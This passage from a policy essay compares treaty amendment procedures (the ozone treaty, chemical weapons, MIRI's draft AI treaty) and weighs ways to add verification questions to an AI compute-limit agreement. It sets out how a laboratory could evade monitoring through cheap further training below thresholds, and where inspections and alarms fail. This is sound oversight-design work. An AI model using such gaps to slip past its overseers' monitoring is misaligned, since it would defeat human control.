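Some of these figures would change with different starting dates. Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s, so the delay for the Chemical Weapons Convention could equally be counted as more than 20 years. In all seven existing regimes, the event that prompted a change came from outside routine monitoring. Bank examiners had noticed some of SVB's weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve tested the wider banking system against persistent inflation and rising interest rates only after SVB's depositors had fled.

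Most of the differences depend on who had to agree. The Federal Reserve and the Italian regulator could each decide alone, without a vote by the companies affected, and both acted within about a year. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took longer to agree, but none could opt out, so the new entries applied to all of them six months later. FATF wrote its rules on terrorist finance fastest, but countries adopted them slowly because each had to pass its own laws.

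Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. They do not explain the range, but a rough calculation supports it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite research showing that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold each year, which is a tenfold fall in 25 months. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, suggested in December 2025 that developers catching up with the leaders might need 60 times less computing each year. That would mean a tenfold fall in about seven months.

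The chemical weapons change took 27 months from the poisoning to full effect, slightly longer than the slowest cycle. The common EU opinion on AI models came about 25 months after ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve and the companies that signed the White House accord acted quickly enough, but the Federal Reserve oversees only American banks and the companies' commitments were voluntary.

### The ozone treaty

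Governments that signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) expected the science to change, so they included a quick way to tighten its limits. The treaty restricts the production and use of chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members can make deeper cuts in a chemical already on the treaty's lists by adopting an "adjustment". They must first try for consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough as a last resort. According to the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, an adjustment takes effect six months after the UN notifies members, unless the decision sets a different date. It binds every member without ratification, including those that voted against it.

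Under the original Montreal Protocol, a majority also had to account for at least half of members' consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the biggest users a near-veto. An amendment replaced this with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other members, so neither group can outvote the other. An AI treaty could use a similar rule to balance the few countries that build the most advanced models against the many that do not.

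UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Members agreed on the first set on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The set they adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). Each set took about eight months to take effect. In the later case, almost two of those months passed before the UN sent out the notice that started the six-month waiting period.

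Members of the Montreal Protocol need an amendment, not an adjustment, to add a chemical to the treaty's lists, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. Manufacturers had adopted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to replace CFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they warm the climate, so the treaty's success had helped to create a new problem. In October 2016, members agreed on the Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs, and it took effect in January 2019 for those that had ratified it. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, reports a projection that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

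Experts must assess the Montreal Protocol's controls at least every four years, and members base adjustments on their findings. The experts may look beyond the chemicals the treaty lists. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) describes the latest review, which covers proposals to cool the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere, a practice the treaty does not regulate. Members can therefore read about a possible danger to the ozone layer years before anyone proposes a rule on it.

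The reporting system was much weaker. Governments report their own production, and by 2010 they were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. In 2018, atmospheric measurements showed that emissions had been rising for several years. Someone was making CFC-11 illegally, and scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The treaty's scientific panel examined the evidence in its *Report on Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, noted that levels were falling again but nobody knew the exact scale of the illegal emissions or how much CFC-11 remained in old foam and equipment (EIA, 2021). It called for a full review of how the treaty monitors and verifies compliance.

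Members were still arguing in November 2025 about gaps between atmospheric measurements and reported emissions (IISD). In July 2026 they were discussing pilot projects for monitoring the atmosphere and how to pay for them (UNEP). The quick procedure, called adjustment, did not help because it can cut what members may produce but cannot give anyone a new right to measure or inspect. An AI treaty with the same procedure could lower its computing limit within a year and still leave inspectors unable to ask what a model can do.

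The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw materials for other products. Experts had assumed that about 0.5 per cent of these chemicals escaped into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, project 3.6 per cent, according to a summary by the refrigeration institute IIR. They estimate that this leakage could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the tropics and polar regions by 6 to 11 years. Removing the exemption would probably take an amendment, because it is part of the treaty's definition of production. The treaty is still working better than any of the arms agreements, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) describes the ozone layer as healing.

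### The amendment article in a draft AI treaty

MIRI has published two versions of a treaty to stop anyone building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. One, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that such a system would kill everyone. The other is the paper by Scher and colleagues. Both would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³, and would monitor any run above 10²².

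The website version creates an international agency with a council of 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV* provides for changes as follows:

- The agency's staff can change definitions and methods if a majority of the council agrees.
- Any state can propose an amendment to the main text, such as a change in an article's purpose, but a third of the states must support considering it.
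- An amendment must be "accepted by all State Parties (with no negative votes)".
- If the council recommends a proposal, it passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days.
- All members meet every three years to review the treaty.

The requirement that every state accept an amendment is hard to reconcile with the 90-day rule. If silence counts as acceptance, a change in the treaty's purpose could bind a country whose parliament had never discussed it. If the 90-day rule applies only to technical changes, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, it adds little, because a majority of the council can already make those changes. The phrase in brackets adds to the confusion, because a state that abstains has neither accepted an amendment nor voted against it.

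The article also omits what happens after an objection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the yearly Conference can override an objection by a two-thirds vote, a power that helped persuade Russia to compromise in 2019. The website's draft also has a yearly conference but gives it no role in amendments, so if one state objects, the proposal apparently fails and its supporters must start again. A single country could therefore block a change of purpose indefinitely.

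Two other articles overlap with this one. Article III lets the yearly conference revise the treaty's annexes on the council's recommendation, while Article XIV lets the staff and the council change definitions by themselves. Since the drafters intend to put most details in annexes, both procedures could apply to the same definition. Article IV puts the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the main text but lets the staff change it under the council's procedure. The council can vote with ten members present, so six votes could be enough to change the limit worldwide. The United States and China would have no veto, so neither is likely to sign.

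Scher and colleagues removed most of these problems by making the council much smaller. In their version it starts with only the United States and China, which must agree on every decision, and an amendment takes effect as soon as they do. This version drops the 90-day rule and the requirement that a third of the states support a proposal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the same arrangement. Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty will be easier to adapt if few parties must approve a change, and that requiring both to agree protects it from short-term pressure to loosen the limits.

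This simplicity disadvantages other countries, which could suggest amendments and attend reviews but would have to accept changes of purpose that they had opposed. To leave, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. The United States and China would each have a veto, as the United States and Russia did under New START, so either could block a question that embarrassed it.

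The paper also treats urgent and ordinary changes differently. The head of its technical body can change a computing limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. One article says that the technical body proposes ordinary changes, and another says that it can make them unless a council member vetoes them. On the second reading, a member would have to object openly to stop an ordinary change but could let an emergency change lapse by doing nothing.

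The draft would work well against the hypothetical laboratory described earlier, because the laboratory's later run of 10²⁴ operations is ten times the limit for further training. Officials could also test any model trained under monitoring and use the results to revise the limits. But a method that needed fewer than 10²² operations would go unmonitored. If the computing required falls threefold a year, a run that takes 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years. The draft's restrictions on research into better training methods are meant to prevent this, but they are a far heavier demand than inspection.

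### Six ways to admit a new question

In the imaginary agreement, two states ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and an inspector may ask only whether a laboratory has exceeded that limit. The laboratory trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses another 10²⁴ to give it the ability both states fear. The states could have prepared for this in at least six ways. The table gives rough ratings based on the record of existing regimes.

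| Provision | Speed | Protection from abuse | Likelihood that states or firms would join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified change of lists | One to two years | Good, since parties see each change in advance | High |
| Catch-all clause | Immediate | Weak without a court or other independent check | Low for rival states; firms must comply if it is law |
| Automatic triggers for inspection | Days | Fair, if false alarms are rare | Moderate |
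| Expert alerts | Weeks | Good, since an alert compels nobody | High |
| Sunset clause with review | Up to the full term | Good | High |
| One reserved question | Months | Good, if the approvers are independent | Moderate |

A simplified change would let the two states lower the limit without a new treaty, but they would first have to know about the danger, and by then the right limit might have changed. Suppose they set out to ban runs of 10²⁴ operations. If the computing needed falls threefold a year, a laboratory could get the same result with 3.3 × 10²³ operations after one year, and with about 8 × 10²² after 27 months, the time the chemical weapons change took. The states would therefore have to set the limit more than ten times lower than the run that alarmed them, which would cover many more harmless projects.

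The voting rules that make this procedure quick also need more than two members. In a large treaty, a majority can override an objection, but in a two-party treaty either party can block a change by objecting. Governments may also leave a quick procedure unused, as they have with the IAEA's annexes, which have not been amended.

A catch-all clause would let the inspector ask about any ability that could cause mass deaths, whatever the size of the training run. In the example, the inspector could ask whether any model could help design a weapon, and the laboratory would have to say yes. The clause has to widen the inspector's rights as well as the ban. The general ban on chemical weapons covered Novichoks but did not let inspectors look for them routinely.

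The inspector would still learn nothing if the laboratory had never tested the model for that ability, which was also the difficulty with HAWK. A suspicious government might also expect a rival to use the clause to ask about anything valuable. Companies face a similar risk from regulators, but they can appeal to a court. Two rival states probably would not accept a court, and in Coe and Vaynman's terms the clause could push inspection past the point where a deal is possible.

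### Automatic alarms and expert warnings

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate that would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with information that companies volunteer. An unusual reading would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. They argue that states do not request challenge inspections when a suspected violator has a powerful protector. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not request one in 25 years, which supports this argument.

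They leave open how sensitive the alarms should be. Suppose the inspectorate checks 1,000 data centres in one country every week, for 52,000 readings a year. A false alarm rate of 1 per cent would cause 520 needless inspections. Both versions of the MIRI treaty allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the council changes the number. To stay within that limit, the alarm could misfire on no more than one reading in 2,600.

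An alarm sensitive enough to catch the imaginary laboratory would constantly raise false alarms. Scher and colleagues measure computing capacity in units of one widely used chip, the H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second. A laboratory with 100,000 of these chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours at full speed, and a few hours of heavy electricity use would look like ordinary activity. Automatic triggers work better for hidden data centres and very large runs, where the physical signs are hard to disguise.

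A panel of outside experts who read the latest research could notice risks that monitoring misses. It might warn that small amounts of further training can add dangerous abilities, much as the ozone treaty's scientists report on problems outside its lists of controlled substances. The EU's scientific panel can already alert the Commission to a model below the computing threshold. Governments and companies have little reason to refuse such a panel, because it can only give advice.

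A warning is of limited use if nobody has the right to follow it up. In the example, the inspector would learn from an expert alert which question to ask, but the agreement would still forbid asking it. The states could borrow a rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. Three-quarters of two states means both, so both would have to object to stop an inquiry that followed an alert.

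Such a rule would give the panel real power, so the choice of its members would matter more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The people best able to spot a new danger are therefore likely to work for the companies under inspection, or want to. The panel would also know little about secret work, and might never hear about the laboratory's later run unless an employee reported it.

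### Agreements that expire

A sunset clause forces the parties to reconsider the whole agreement by a set date. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) draws on a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, most of which had a fixed term. Koremenos argues that a time limit can make cooperation last longer, because states will accept more demanding terms if they can renegotiate them.

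Koremenos's main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to keep prices stable. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing, wanted room to expand. Both sides could sign because the agreement had a fixed term, and they changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent between the first agreement and the last. Koremenos thinks the United States, which joined mainly to support Latin American economies during the Cold War, would probably have refused a permanent agreement.

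Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states choose fixed terms more often when the future is uncertain and they are wary of risk, and less often when fixed terms are burdensome. The abstract of *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) reports that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate. Both findings suggest that a fixed term would suit an AI agreement, where uncertainty is high and delay is harmful. But the states may not learn much during the term. In Koremenos's earlier model, *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), renegotiation is less valuable when outside events make it hard to tell how an agreement is working. If AI accidents became rarer during the term, for example, the states might not know whether the agreement or better software was the cause.

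Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, applies the idea to a limit on training runs. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. The plan draws on the Vienna Convention, under which governments agreed to study ozone depletion before restricting anything, but Finke would impose restrictions from the start because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer. The plan is designed for loosening limits, but a conference that could relax them could also add questions.

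Finke rates fixed terms highly on precedent and ease of checking, since nobody can dispute a date, but poorly on how well they track the actual danger. Developers who expected the limit to end could spend the last year preparing enormous training runs, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure. Finke also recommends letting a state withdraw after four months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its interests. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken about four months, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one. The MIRI treaty requires 12 months' notice.

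The parties may also disagree about how long the agreement should last for another reason. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become more powerful gives something up if it accepts an agreement that is difficult to leave. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China expected to catch up, it would want a short agreement that was easy to leave, while the United States might prefer to lock in its advantage.

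A deadline does not ensure that the parties will add anything. The EU–US agreement on bank transfers renews itself every year and still covers only terrorism. The United States and Russia extended New START without adding Russia's new weapons. Congress used a renewal of Section 702 to add drugs, but let the whole law lapse two years later. Negotiators must therefore choose whether existing monitoring continues by default or lapses unless renewed. The risk of a lapse puts more pressure on the parties to agree, but also lets each side threaten to end the monitoring.

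Suppose the imaginary agreement had a five-year term and the laboratory made its later run at the end of the second year. The inspector would then keep asking the wrong question for three more years. For a danger that appears at a random moment, the average wait is half the term, or two and a half years. In that time, the computing needed would fall about 16-fold if it fell threefold each year. Reviews every three years, as in the MIRI treaty, would cut the average wait to 18 months. Yearly renewal would cut it to six months, but the parties would hardly finish one negotiation before starting the next.

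### One question held in reserve

The agreement could also let the verifier ask one question a year that is not on the list. An independent panel would have to approve the question after finding that the danger was new and serious and that the question was no broader than necessary. The panel could restrict the answer to yes or no. The right to ask it would lapse after a year unless the parties added the question to the list.

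None of the existing regimes has quite this power, but parts of it have worked. The American surveillance court approved the collection of intelligence on drugs seven weeks after refusing the first request, so independent approval can be quick without being automatic. Europol accepted all the first American requests for bank data while also benefiting from the searches. The members of an AI panel should therefore have no use for the information they let others collect. Each state could name one member, but the two states would have to agree on a third, and their disagreements would soon centre on that person.

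A state can judge the risk of one narrow question much more easily than that of an open-ended clause, which should make it more willing to sign. But even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a valuable secret. If a laboratory admitted that a small amount of further training had produced a dangerous ability, a rival would learn that the method worked and might copy it. To prevent this, the inspector could ask only whether any of the laboratory's models had the ability, not how they acquired it.

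The laboratory in the example would then have to answer yes if it had tested its model. If it had not, it could truthfully say that it knew of no such ability. The panel would therefore need the power to approve tests as well as questions, and the laboratory would have to run the tests with an inspector present. This is a larger concession, and the state with the more advanced laboratory would be slower to make it.

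A limit of one question a year also has the same problem as the 1963 inspection quotas, because an inspector who used the question in March could not ask about a new danger in June.
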